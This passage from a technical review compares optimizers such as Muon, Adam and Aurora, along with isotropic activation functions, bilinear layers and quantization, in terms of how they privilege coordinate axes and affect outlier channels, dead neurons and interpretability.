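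The gradient G with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has strength 4 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). Setting both strengths to 1 gives its polar factor, the identity matrix. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees with a matrix Q gives the gradient QG, with rows (1.41, −1.41) and (2.83, 2.83). These rows are perpendicular, so rescaling each to length 1 gives the polar factor of QG. Adam's first step, by contrast, depends only on the sign of each gradient entry.

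| Optimizer | Step computed from G, then rotated | Step computed from the rotated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | Rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Adam, first step | Rows (0, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) | Rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) |

Rotating the residual stream rotates the outputs of every matrix that writes to it and the inputs of every matrix that reads from it. Rotating a matrix's gradient on either side rotates Muon's update in the same way, so Muon gives the stream's channels no special role. This agrees with Singh's test of identical models, in which the rotated copies trained with Muon diverged no more than rounding-sized differences would explain.

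### Shampoo, SOAP and Lion

Several other optimizers use the matrix structure of the weights. Shampoo keeps running sums A of GGᵀ and B of GᵀG over past gradients, and takes the step A^(−1/4) G B^(−1/4). Rotating the outputs by Q turns A into QAQᵀ, so the step rotates by Q too. If A and B contain only the current gradient, the fractional powers cancel its singular values exactly and the step is UVᵀ, the same as Muon's without momentum.

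SOAP takes the main directions of A and B as its axes and runs Adam's calculation along them. If the gradients are rotated, these axes rotate with them, so Adam's inputs stay the same. SOAP is therefore rotation-equivariant even though it rescales each entry separately. This fits He and colleagues' finding that SOAP produces much weaker outliers than AdamW. Lion, which uses only signs, fails the two-by-two test, as Adam's first step does.

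Compute and memory requirements largely determine which of these optimizers a developer can use. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four optimizers on a cluster of 512 TPUs, Google's AI chips. The memory figures in the table are theoretical.

| Optimizer | Rotation-equivariant | Training speed | Memory relative to Adam |
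|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | 100% | 1 |
| Muon | Yes | 97.9% | 0.67 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 75.5% | 3.1 |
| SOAP | Yes | Not reported, because preparing the program took at least 3 hours | 2.8 |

Muon is thus the only equivariant optimizer in the comparison that takes about as much compute to run as Adam. It also needs fewer steps to reach a given loss, so developers have a reason to adopt it unrelated to outliers or interpretability.

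### Which parameters stay with Adam

Developers who use Muon typically still train the normalization gains, the embedding matrix (one vector per vocabulary token) and the output matrix (which turns the final vector into token scores) with Adam, according to Dewulf and colleagues. The gains form a list rather than a matrix, so they have no polar factor to compute. Park and colleagues found that applying Muon to the embeddings slowed training by another 6%, and they cite earlier evidence that Adam trains embeddings better.

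*Token Geometry* (2026) explains why embeddings may be a poor fit for Muon. A hidden layer receives arbitrary vectors, so any direction in its input space can matter. The model looks up embeddings one row at a time, so mixtures of tokens are not meaningful inputs to the embedding matrix. The paper also reports that training for DeepSeek-V4, a large open-weight language model, switched only the linear layers to Muon and kept Adam for the embedding and output matrices.

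Each embedding row goes straight into the residual stream, so Adam still favours the stream's axes where the stream begins.

*Token Geometry* proposes an alternative called Ember. Its simplest form divides a token's whole gradient vector by one number, computed from that token's past gradients, and performs almost as well as Adam on a small GPT-2 model. This form is equivariant to rotations of the stream, because rotation does not change the vector's length. The full version also has a factor for each channel, which is not equivariant. The paper argues that this factor stays close to 1 because it averages over a large vocabulary. This agrees with the finding by Maes and colleagues that rotating each token's vector separately does no noticeable harm to training.

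### Which models use Muon

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) addressed the practical obstacles to using Muon on large models, including training billions of parameters on trillions of tokens, computing polar factors for matrices spread over many machines, and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that Muon trains nearly twice as fast as Adam and SGD across a wide range of model sizes.

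Several developers of large open-weight models have since adopted Muon. Dewulf and colleagues cite the technical reports of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Trinity Large, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* adds Kimi K2 Thinking. Smaller examples include Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Essential AI, and Laguna-XS.2, which has 33.4 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Developers of closed models publish less about their training, so we can't infer much from this list about how common Muon is among them.

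### What it took to remove the outliers

Park and colleagues tested whether Muon would prevent outliers in a language model of realistic size. They trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-architecture model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the optimizer and two other components that could favour the axes.

One change replaced the separate normalization gains with a single learned gain γ, so that the layer computes γx/‖x‖. Fixed scales had failed because a small one slowed early training and a larger one made later training unstable. The other change added a learned square matrix after the embedding matrix and another before the output matrix. The first of these projections mixes the channels, so Adam no longer trains the embeddings along the axes of the residual stream. After training, engineers can multiply both projections into the neighbouring matrices, which gives the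 finished model the standard design.

The table gives each model's average score over ten benchmarks, in percent, once with 16-bit numbers and once with weights, activations and stored attention values all rounded to 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a single outlier spreads those values so far apart that most ordinary numbers round to the same one.

| Optimizer | Single gain | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit score | 4-bit score |
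|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon for embeddings too | No | No | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

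Switching the hidden layers to Muon reduced the kurtosis by only 13%. Switching the embeddings as well reduced it by 80%, so much of what remained came from training the embeddings with Adam. The separate gains mattered even more, as in Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam models. The two changes together brought the excess kurtosis almost to zero. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers forming anywhere in the network spread throughout it, which would explain why partial fixes fail.

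If DeepSeek-V4 and the other large models that use Muon keep ordinary normalization gains and train their embeddings with Adam, they correspond to the second row of the table and should still have outlier channels.

Park and colleagues did not test a model with the single gain and Muon applied to every matrix, including the embeddings. In theory, that combination should have zero excess kurtosis without a projection, because it has no separate gains and no coordinate-wise optimizer. They also did not test Adam with both architectural changes, so the table doesn't prove that Muon was necessary. It probably was, because Adam produced outliers despite a single gain in earlier experiments by Elhage and colleagues.

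Kurtosis is also an imperfect guide to how well a model tolerates rounding. The model that used Muon for its embeddings had far lower kurtosis than the one that used Adam for them, but it scored lower at 4 bits. It may have had weaknesses that kurtosis does not measure, such as a poor spread of weight values.

### One trillion tokens, and attention sinks without outliers

Park and colleagues then used the full recipe, which they call Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, to train a model on one trillion tokens. Kurtosis stayed low throughout. After rounding to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens and also rounded to 4 bits. Twelve open models of similar size, rounded in the same way, scored between 26.2 and 29.3.

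An average of 26.5 is close to guessing, since several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with four options. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the Adam model scored 25.7 and the new model scored 45.9. Both scored about 50 on WinoGrande, which is no better than chance because every question has two options. The new model had also lost some ability, but it still worked.

These figures come from the simplest method, which rounds each number to the nearest available level. Methods that rotate the activations first make the Adam model work well too. The best of them lowered its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from about 14,500 to 14.9, compared with 13.7 for the new model. The training recipe therefore helps most when engineers want to round a model without further processing.

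Removing the outliers did not remove attention sinks. Park and colleagues searched for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean and found them in the Adam model, mainly at punctuation and similar tokens, but found none in the new model. The new model's heads still attended heavily to the first tokens.

The two models produce the same pattern in different ways. In the Adam model, a few very large channels in the queries and keys push the attention scores of most tokens far below zero, so only the sink gets a sizeable weight. In the new model, the scores are balanced around zero and the query and key values are spread over many channels. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the scores (0, −10) and (5, −5) give the same weights. Park and colleagues conclude that attention sinks do not by themselves cause very large activations. Their analysis, which they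 describe as preliminary, covers only one pair of models, but it fits the GPT-2 results of Kaul and colleagues.

The study's largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models whose developers have adopted Muon, and the study does not compare Muon with Shampoo or SOAP in a full training run.

### A retracted result on fine-tuning

Many developers adapt an existing model instead of training a new one, so it matters whether Muon helps at that stage. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) seemed to show in *Advancing Model Refinement* that it does. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Adam and with Muon, then rounded its weights to 4 bits. They reported that rounding reduced the accuracy of the Muon versions less on six of eight benchmarks.

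A correction to the paper withdraws the result. The training software had silently replaced the chosen optimizer with its default, so both groups used AdamW. Each comparison also relied on a single rounding of the model, and repeated roundings of the same model differ by up to several points on these benchmarks. The apparent advantage on six benchmarks therefore shows how easily small differences can arise by chance. The 9-point gap that Park and colleagues measured is larger, but it also comes from one pair of trained models. It is still unknown whether fine-tuning with Muon changes the outliers that Adam has already created.

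### Muon and the neuron axis

In an MLP layer, each matrix that reads from the residual stream (gated layers have two) has one row per neuron and one column per channel. Muon's equivariance applies to the rows as well as the columns, so rotating the neurons' gradients into mixtures of one another rotates Muon's step in the same way. The layer itself lacks this symmetry because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Under Muon, therefore, only the activation function privileges the neurons, whereas under Adam the optimizer does too.

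This difference has a cost when a layer has more neurons than channels, as ordinary MLP layers do. In that case, the polar factor can be written as

polar(M) = M(MᵀM)^(−1/2)

so every neuron's step is its own row of M multiplied by the same shared matrix. A neuron whose gradients are small compared with the others therefore takes small steps. Suppose three neurons read from two channels, and their rows of M are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0.03, 0). The polar factor has rows of about (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0), so the third neuron moves only 1% as far as the others. On its first step, Adam would move the third neuron's weight as far as the first neuron's.

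Dewulf and colleagues argue that this can reinforce itself. A neuron that takes small steps learns little and contributes little to the output, which keeps its gradients small. In the models they trained with Muon, the neurons formed two groups. Most took steps of about average size, and the rest took steps close to zero and did not recover. This happened with both SwiGLU and squared ReLU activations.

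The problem does not arise when a matrix has at least as many columns as rows. The rows of its polar factor then all have length 1, so every neuron takes the same size step. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which replace one wide MLP layer with many narrow ones and use only a few per token. These narrow layers often have fewer neurons than the stream has channels, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in them.

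They then looked for dead neurons in two open-weight models that other teams had trained with Muon. They held the weights fixed and collected gradient momentum over 1,000 batches of text. They counted a neuron as dead if its share of Muon's step was below 1% of the average in both input matrices and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

| Model | Neurons examined | Dead neurons | Where they occur |
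|---|---|---|---|
| Rnj-1 | 524,288 | 5,633 (1.1%) | Mostly in the first ten layers |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 8,192 in the first layer | 2,341 (28.6%) | The only ordinary MLP layer in the model |

Nearly all the neurons that were dead on one kind of text were also dead on others, including mathematics and code, which suggests that they are not simply specialized for something rare. But the researchers, who call this part of their work preliminary, could not observe either model's training, and a neuron that holds a stable feature could also have small gradients. The researchers also did not examine comparable models trained with Adam, so the counts alone do not show that Muon caused the neurons to die.

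More than a quarter of the neurons in the first layer of Laguna-XS.2 are nearly silent. Ablating them should have little effect, which makes the layer easier to survey. But if the layer needs to represent as many features as it would with all its neurons working, the other 5,851 have to share the extra features.

### Row normalization brings neurons back

The remedy is to make the rows of the step more equal in length. *NorMuon* rescales the rows after computing the polar factor, using stored statistics on the size of each neuron's updates. It reports 21.74% better training efficiency than Adam and 11.31% better than Muon. Dewulf and colleagues found that a version without stored statistics, applied only to matrices with more rows than columns, trained even better and left no dead neurons.

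However, if the rows are rescaled afterwards, the result is no longer a polar factor. If an m × n matrix with m > n has perpendicular columns of length 1, its squared entries add up to n, so its m rows can't all have length 1, but they can all have length √(n/m). Aurora, the optimizer that Dewulf and colleagues propose, looks for a step with such columns and rows of equal length by alternating between equalizing the rows and recomputing the polar factor, two or three times per step.

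Aurora reached a lower loss and higher average benchmark scores than Muon in models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. At the larger size, the Aurora model scored 9.1 points higher than the Muon model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Aurora's lead also grew with the width of the MLP layers, as expected if dead neurons caused the gap. Tilde Research, which developed Aurora, ran these experiments, and the models are small by current standards.

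Aurora's row normalization makes the optimizer favour the neuron axes but not the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream turns a neuron's row m into mR, which has the same length, so Aurora's step still rotates with the stream. Mixing the neurons changes the lengths of the rows, so Aurora is not equivariant under such mixing. An improvement made purely for training speed has thus given the neuron axes a special status in the optimizer again, in addition to the one they have from the activation function.

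Rotation tests by Maes and colleagues suggested that Adam gains its speed by scaling each neuron and token separately. NorMuon and Aurora add this scaling for neurons, and the simplest form of Ember adds it for tokens. If optimizers continue to develop in this direction, one cause of outlier channels would disappear, but the neuron basis would stay privileged.

### What models trained with Muon represent

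Ruan and colleagues compared the internal activations of models that differed only in their optimizer. They trained two GPT-2 models on web text and two image classifiers on ImageNet, tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, and repeated the runs with three random seeds. One of their measures was effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations use. If qᵢ is the share of the total squared strength that lies along direction i, then

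effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Activations spread evenly over k directions have an effective rank of k. The table gives averages over 12 layers for the smaller GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) and for ViT-S, an image transformer.

| Optimizer | GPT-2, effective rank | GPT-2, share in top 10 directions | ViT-S, effective rank | ViT-S, share in top 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.1 | 86.3% | 1.9 | 96.4% |
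| SGD | Not tested | Not tested | 3.4 | 92.0% |
| Muon | 16.0 | 82.7% | 6.9 | 89.0% |

Rotation changes neither measure, so these differences do not depend on whether large values sit in single channels. They mean that a few shared directions dominate the activations less under Muon. Such directions distort cosine similarities and can leave many features of a sparse autoencoder unused, so cosine similarity and sparse autoencoders may both work better with Muon. The improvement in GPT-2 is modest, though, because 10 of its 768 directions still hold 83% of the total.

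The Muon models were also more useful for other tasks. Ruan and colleagues froze the image models and trained a new linear classifier on their activations for each of four datasets, including food photographs and satellite images. Muon matched or beat Adam and SGD on all four. The GPT-2 models trained with Muon also had lower perplexity on text with typing errors and after fine-tuning on instructions. Ruan and colleagues proved that, for a simplified linear classifier, Muon reaches a higher effective rank than Adam or gradient descent at the same training loss. These results don't show whether a person would find the features easier to understand.

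No study appears to have compared how readable neurons are, or how well sparse autoencoders work, in otherwise identical models trained with Adam and with Muon. The nearest evidence about neurons comes from Bird's small autoencoders, whose activations aligned with the activation function's directions even though their optimizer, like Muon, was equivariant. Neurons should therefore stay somewhat aligned with features under Muon. Adam's separate scaling of each neuron might strengthen the alignment, but Bird's experiments could not detect that.

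Researchers could test this directly by training pairs of language models to the same loss, one of them with Muon, and scoring descriptions of their neurons. Repeating the scoring after a random rotation of the hidden layer would show how much of the score depends on the axes. Researchers would also need to train several sparse autoencoders on each model and compare the features across random seeds. Dead neurons would lower the Muon model's average score even if its working neurons were just as easy to describe, so they would have to report dead and working neurons separately.

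## Layers that treat every direction alike

With an equivariant optimizer such as Muon, only the activation function still privileges an MLP layer's neuron axes. Engineers could remove this last cause by choosing a rotation-equivariant activation function, but only one family of functions qualifies, and it gives a layer much less flexibility than ReLU or SwiGLU does. Both kinds of function take negligible compute, so the case for switching depends on how well the resulting models perform. Small image networks have done well with rotation-equivariant functions, but nobody appears to have published a language model that uses one. Bilinear layers are a milder change that keeps the neurons but lets researchers analyse the layer without referring to them.

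### The only possible form

For any nonzero vector x, let R be the matrix that leaves x in place and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. An equivariant activation function f satisfies f(Rx) = Rf(x), and since Rx = x, this becomes f(x) = Rf(x). R reverses the part of f(x) that is perpendicular to x, so that part equals its own negative and must be zero. Therefore, f(x) = gx for some number g.

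This number could still vary from one vector to another. If y has the same length as x, however, some rotation R turns x into y, and then f(y) = Rf(x) = gRx = gy. All vectors of the same length therefore share the same g:

f(x) = g(‖x‖)x

The function can stretch or shrink a vector by an amount that depends on its length, but it can't turn the vector towards another direction. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, calls such functions isotropic. The main example is a version of tanh:

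f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and isotropic tanh returns (0.60, 0.80), which points in the same direction. Elementwise tanh returns (0.995, 0.999), which lies almost on the diagonal. The two functions give the same output for vectors along an axis.

RMSNorm with a single gain gives every vector the same length, so an isotropic function placed directly after it would only multiply by a constant. In a transformer's MLP layer, a weight matrix between the two lets the length vary again.

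### One gate for the whole layer

An MLP layer with an isotropic function computes

W₂f(W₁x) = g(‖W₁x‖) W₂W₁x

The isotropic layer is a fixed linear map multiplied by one number, which acts as a single gate for the whole layer. A ReLU layer with 16,384 neurons has 16,384 gates, each opened or closed by its own neuron's input.

An isotropic function multiplies all the features in an input by the same number, so it cannot filter them separately. If the readings are (3, 0.2) and the 0.2 is noise, a ReLU with a threshold can remove it. Isotropic tanh returns (0.99, 0.07), so the noise is still one fifteenth the size of the feature. If the 0.2 were a real but weak feature, isotropic tanh would shrink it to 0.07 next to the strong one but leave it at 0.20 when it occurred alone.

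An isotropic layer is also poor at building new features. A ReLU neuron can learn to fire only when two features occur together, and a wide ReLU layer can detect thousands of such combinations. An isotropic layer computes its hidden vector by applying a linear map to the input and rescaling the result. With a bias, the scaling factor can respond to a particular combination of features, but it scales the whole output.

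Extra width does not help. If the residual stream has 4,096 channels and the hidden layer has 16,384 neurons, the vectors W₁x fill at most 4,096 dimensions of the hidden space. One can therefore write W₁ = QT, where T has 4,096 rows and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying by Q preserves lengths, so f(QTx) = Qf(Tx), and the layer equals

(W₂Q) f(Tx)

which needs only 4,096 hidden coordinates. A bias adds at most one more. Ganev, van Laarhoven and Walters proposed this kind of compression in *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks* (2022). In a plain stack of such layers, none can usefully be more than one coordinate wider than the layer before it.

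Each added layer adds only one gate. Bird shows that a stack of isotropic layers of any depth reduces to a simple sum. With ten activation functions, the output is one fixed matrix times the input, plus eleven fixed vectors, and the nonlinearity enters only through ten numbers that scale these terms. Little of the computation is therefore nonlinear, but Bird presents this form as an advantage because a GPU can compute all the large matrix products at the same time, leaving only small steps to do in order.

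It is unclear how much this limits what deep isotropic networks can learn. A universal approximation theorem guarantees that a sufficiently wide elementwise network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Bird notes that isotropic networks have no general theorem of this kind, although Ganev and colleagues proved one for a particular radial function.

### What the activation function costs

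With 4,096 channels in the stream and 16,384 neurons, the two weight matrices need 2 × 4,096 × 16,384, or about 134 million, multiply-adds per token. An elementwise activation function needs about 16 thousand operations. An isotropic one needs about 33 thousand, because it first sums the squares of the hidden values to get the length and then rescales each value. The two functions account for about 0.01% and 0.02% of the total, so the difference in operations between them is negligible.

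With the compression above, an isotropic layer needs only 4,097 hidden coordinates to compute anything a full-width isotropic layer can, which takes about 34 million multiply-adds. This would be a large saving if the small layer matched a full-width elementwise layer. But the saved computation is only enough for three more isotropic layers with one gate each, while the elementwise layer has 16,384 gates. The choice therefore depends on which design reaches the lower loss for the same amount of computation, and nobody appears to have measured this for language models.

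### Functions that act on blocks of coordinates

A compromise is to split the hidden vector into blocks and apply a radial function to each block separately. If xⱼ is the part of x in block j, the function multiplies xⱼ by g(‖xⱼ‖). Rotating the coordinates within a block rotates the output in the same way, but a rotation that mixes coordinates from different blocks does not. The architecture therefore privileges each block's subspace but not any particular axes within it. Rotary position embedding has the same effect on the coordinate pairs of queries and keys.

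In a hidden layer of 16,384 coordinates, the block size determines both the number of gates and the number of independent angles by which one can rotate the space without changing the function the layer computes.

| Block size | Gates | Free angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (elementwise) | 16,384 | 0 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 24,576 |
| 64 | 256 | 516,096 |
| 16,384 (isotropic) | 1 | 134,209,536 |

Grouping hidden units into blocks of four keeps a quarter of the gates but restores only about 0.02% of the rotational freedom. The hidden layer no longer wastes its width, since each block is much smaller than the residual stream. To allow rotations within a block, the function must be radial there. Taking the largest value in each block, for example, would still single out the axes.

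In a layer that applies one gate to each block of coordinates, a researcher would have to describe blocks instead of neurons. The length of a block's vector could indicate how strongly something is present, and its direction could indicate what it is. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, use this scheme and apply a squashing function to the length of each small block. The blocks are interpretable only if training gives each one a coherent meaning. Features in the same block also share a gate, so they interfere with each other as they do in an isotropic layer.

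### What happens to the representations

In the experiments with artificial sets of preferred directions, activations followed whatever directions the function favoured, but every function tested favoured some. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared elementwise functions with isotropic ones, which favour no direction.

The networks were again small CIFAR and MNIST autoencoders, trained with the same precautions, that compressed each image into at most 32 numbers. For every pair of axes in the compressed layer, Bird selected the activation vectors with more than 75% of their length in the plane of those two axes, projected them onto that plane, and overlaid the projections from all the planes.

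With elementwise tanh, the vectors started out diffuse and gathered into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them. In some networks, beams at other angles drifted during training until they reached an axis. With isotropic tanh, the vectors spread smoothly in all directions. Bird found the same contrast between elementwise and isotropic versions of Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Leaky ReLU does not level off for large inputs as tanh does, so the elementwise form they share is a more likely cause of the beams than the leveling off.

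Clusters can still form without an elementwise function, but they no longer seem to be tied to the axes. In autoencoders with three compressed layers instead of one, some isotropic networks developed dense regions, mostly in directions unrelated to the axes. Bird attributes these regions to the images.

Bird judged the plots by eye and says that the method still needs numerical measures. Overlaying the planes also exaggerates chance variation along the axes, because a vector near one axis appears in many planes. Bird demonstrated this with random data that had no structure. The same effect inflates one of the paper's counts. For networks with 18 compressed coordinates, about 2,000 projections met the 75% threshold in the isotropic case and about 200,000 in the elementwise case, which Bird takes as a sign that the great majority of activations align with the axes. But a vector lying along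 one axis appears in 17 of the 153 planes, so the 200,000 projections could come from about 12,000 of CIFAR's 50,000 training images. This is still a strong concentration, and the contrast between the two functions remains.

The result matters beyond the study of single neurons, because sparse autoencoders also need activations that are sums of a few recurring directions. Bird warns that isotropic functions produce smooth distributions that make many current interpretability tools less effective, and that a developer could deliberately use them to make a model harder to audit. In theory, networks built from isotropic layers might also store fewer features, or store them in a form that is harder to separate, because these layers lack the thresholds on individual coordinates that make superposition practical. Smooth activations in a layer of 18 numbers don't establish either outcome for a language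 model, where the data are far more varied and attention adds its own nonlinearity.

### How isotropic networks perform

Both of Bird's papers compare isotropic functions with the elementwise functions they resemble. The autoencoder experiments measure how accurately a network reconstructs images it was not trained on, and the classifier experiments measure how often it classifies them correctly. "Standardized" pixels are shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

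| Task | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing CIFAR, standardized pixels | Tanh | Isotropic better for every network shape |
| Compressing CIFAR, raw pixels | Tanh | Mixed |
| Compressing MNIST, standardized pixels | Tanh | Isotropic better for every shape but one |
| Compressing CIFAR, better of raw and standardized pixels | Leaky ReLU | Isotropic better for every shape, by a large margin |
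| Classifying CIFAR and Caltech256 photographs | Tanh | Isotropic usually considerably better |
| Classifying MNIST digits and EMNIST letters | Tanh | Elementwise better |

Compression is a favourable test for isotropic functions because it requires preserving information, which a nearly linear layer does well, while elementwise functions distort directions for little benefit. The MNIST autoencoders worked best with no additional hidden layers, which suggests that the task needs few nonlinear steps. Bird also expects isotropic functions to be particularly suitable for reconstruction and says the advantage may not extend to transformers.

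The classification results are more relevant. Bird found that elementwise tanh became much worse as networks grew deeper or wider, while isotropic tanh declined less, so part of the advantage may come from easier training. But tanh is a weak baseline, because modern networks mostly use ReLU, GELU and gated functions instead. Bird calls isotropic tanh a placeholder and thinks a search could find better isotropic functions. The 2026 paper only sketches how the approach would extend to convolutional networks and transformers. All these networks are also small, so they provide little evidence about whether one gate per layer would be enough for a large language model.

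### Adding and removing neurons

The freedom to rotate a hidden layer also has a practical use, which is the main subject of Bird's 2026 paper. In an elementwise layer, deleting a neuron usually changes the output, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear step to a mixture of inputs. In an isotropic layer, an engineer can first rotate the neurons into a more convenient set. The singular value decomposition W₁ = RΛQᵀ gives

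W₂f(W₁x + b) = (W₂R) f(ΛQᵀx + Rᵀb)

because f(Rz) = Rf(z). Each new neuron reads a single direction of the input, with a strength equal to its singular value. A neuron whose singular value and bias are both zero always outputs zero, so adding one leaves the network's output exactly as it was. To make the layer smaller, the engineer deletes the neuron with the smallest singular value. Its bias b₀ also contributed to the length of the hidden vector, and this contribution would be lost. Bird therefore adds a constant o to the squared length inside the function and increases it by b₀² when the neuron goes.

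Bird tested this on classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Adding 75 neurons changed the output scores by less than 0.001%, about what rounding errors would cause. Removing 25 changed them by 0.7–1%, removing 50 by about 4%, and removing 75 by about 63%, all without retraining. The rotation and resizing took less than 0.04 seconds, while one pass through the training data took 19 seconds.

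Bird then let the width of each layer change during training. Each layer kept a small reserve of neurons with singular values below 0.95. The procedure added neurons when training used the reserve and deleted some when the reserve grew too large. In 25 runs with random initial widths, the networks classified digits, then digits and clothing, then digits, clothing and letters, and finally clothing alone. The layers generally grew as Bird added tasks and shrank as he removed them, and accuracy was about the same as that of networks with fixed widths. In some runs, though, a deeper layer became wider than the first and kept growing. By the compression argument, widening such a layer beyond the width of the preceding layer plus one cannot increase what it can compute. Bird notes that compression might force these layers to shrink but would also change how they learn.

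The same procedure would remove most of the hidden layer in a transformer. A matrix from 4,096 channels to 16,384 neurons has at most 4,096 nonzero singular values, so at least 12,288 of the rotated neurons would not depend on the input. The residual stream is harder to resize, because every layer that reads from or writes to it would have to rotate together.

Bird also describes a rotation meant for interpretability. It comes from independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding directions along which a set of signals varies as independently as possible. Applying this rotation to an isotropic layer would make each neuron correspond to one component, and researchers could monitor those neurons directly. They would have to give up the simplified weights from the singular value decomposition, because the two methods almost always produce different rotations. The components would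 also be meaningful only to the extent that they match features.

The optimizer could still privilege the layer's axes. Adam's averages of squared gradients do not contain enough information to compute the averages for rotated weights. Bird finds that rotating a layer during training therefore changes how Adam trains it afterwards, but should not affect Muon if the momentum is rotated too. Removing every preferred axis from an MLP layer would thus require both an isotropic function and an equivariant optimizer, which rules out Aurora.

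### Bilinear layers and their tensor

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without SiLU. It computes

W((Ux) ⊙ (Vx))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Like other gated layers, it still singles out the neuron axes, and it has a separate gate for every neuron. But its output is a sum of products of two linear readings, and researchers can rearrange this sum until the neurons drop out.

Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the rows of U and V for neuron i. Output number k is

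Σᵢ Wₖᵢ (uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x) = xᵀBₖx, with Bₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each output k has its own matrix Bₖ, which holds a weight for every pair of input channels. Stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. Since xᵀBₖx equals xᵀBₖᵀx, replacing each matrix with the average of itself and its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the output.

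To study an output direction a, such as the one that raises the score of a certain word, a researcher adds up the matrices Bₖ with weights aₖ. The result is a symmetric matrix, which has perpendicular unit eigenvectors eⱼ with eigenvalues λⱼ, and the layer's output along a is

Σⱼ λⱼ (eⱼ·x)²

Each eigenvector is an input direction that raises or lowers the output, depending on the sign of its eigenvalue. Rotating the residual stream rotates the eigenvectors and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

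Suppose a single neuron multiplies x₁ by x₂. The matrix has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −0.5. For x = (3, 2), the eigenvectors contribute 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to x₁x₂ = 6. Another layer could compute the same function with two neurons, one squaring x₁ + x₂ and the other squaring x₁ − x₂, since a quarter of the difference between these squares is x₁x₂. The two layers have different neurons but the same tensor and eigenvectors.

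Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used this method in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). In image classifiers, a few eigenvectors accounted for most of what the layer did for each category, and some of them looked like parts of the digits they detected. The researchers also constructed misleading inputs for the classifiers from the weights alone. In small language models, they used sparse autoencoders to choose the output directions, and found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of a word after "not". Interpreting neurons or training an autoencoder requires running the model on a lot of text. The eigenvectors come directly from the weights, so they also describe how the layer would respond to inputs absent from that text.

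The method has limits. Like singular vectors, the eigenvectors for one output direction are perpendicular, so they cannot all match features in superposition. The researcher must also choose the output directions, and in a language model the useful ones may come from an autoencoder and inherit its instabilities. The full tensor for a stream of 4,096 channels has about 69 billion entries, though the matrix for a single output direction has about 17 million. Analysing several layers together is harder, because their combined output is no longer quadratic in the input.

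Bilinear layers lose little accuracy compared with gated layers that include an activation function, at least in small models. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer compared several designs using transformers with the same number of parameters. The final loss on unseen text was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with a bilinear layer and 1.636 with SwiGLU, so the bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Pearce and colleagues also describe bilinear layers as competitive, but they worked mostly with small models. Many developers of large language models chose SwiGLU, and nobody appears to have published a comparison with bilinear layers at the scale of current models. Removing SiLU also saves almost no computation, because a gated layer with the same 134 million multiply-adds has about 10,900 neurons and SiLU adds only one simple operation for each.

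## Quantization and the rotations used with it

Engineers usually quantize a model after training, storing its weights and activations in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory and time. Rounding acts on each number separately, so the errors depend on the choice of axes, and outlier channels make them much larger. A common remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding them. This spreads the residual stream's special coordinates across many channels but leaves the MLP neurons unchanged. By contrast, training a network with very coarse weights ties the weights to the axes from the start.

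### Why one large coordinate ruins the rounding

The simplest 4-bit scheme stores each number as an integer from −7 to 7, together with one scale s for a whole group of numbers, such as one token's activation vector. For N bits, the scale and the rounded values are

s = max|x| / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

x̂ = s · round(x/s)

The largest number in the group therefore sets the distance between neighbouring levels for all the others.

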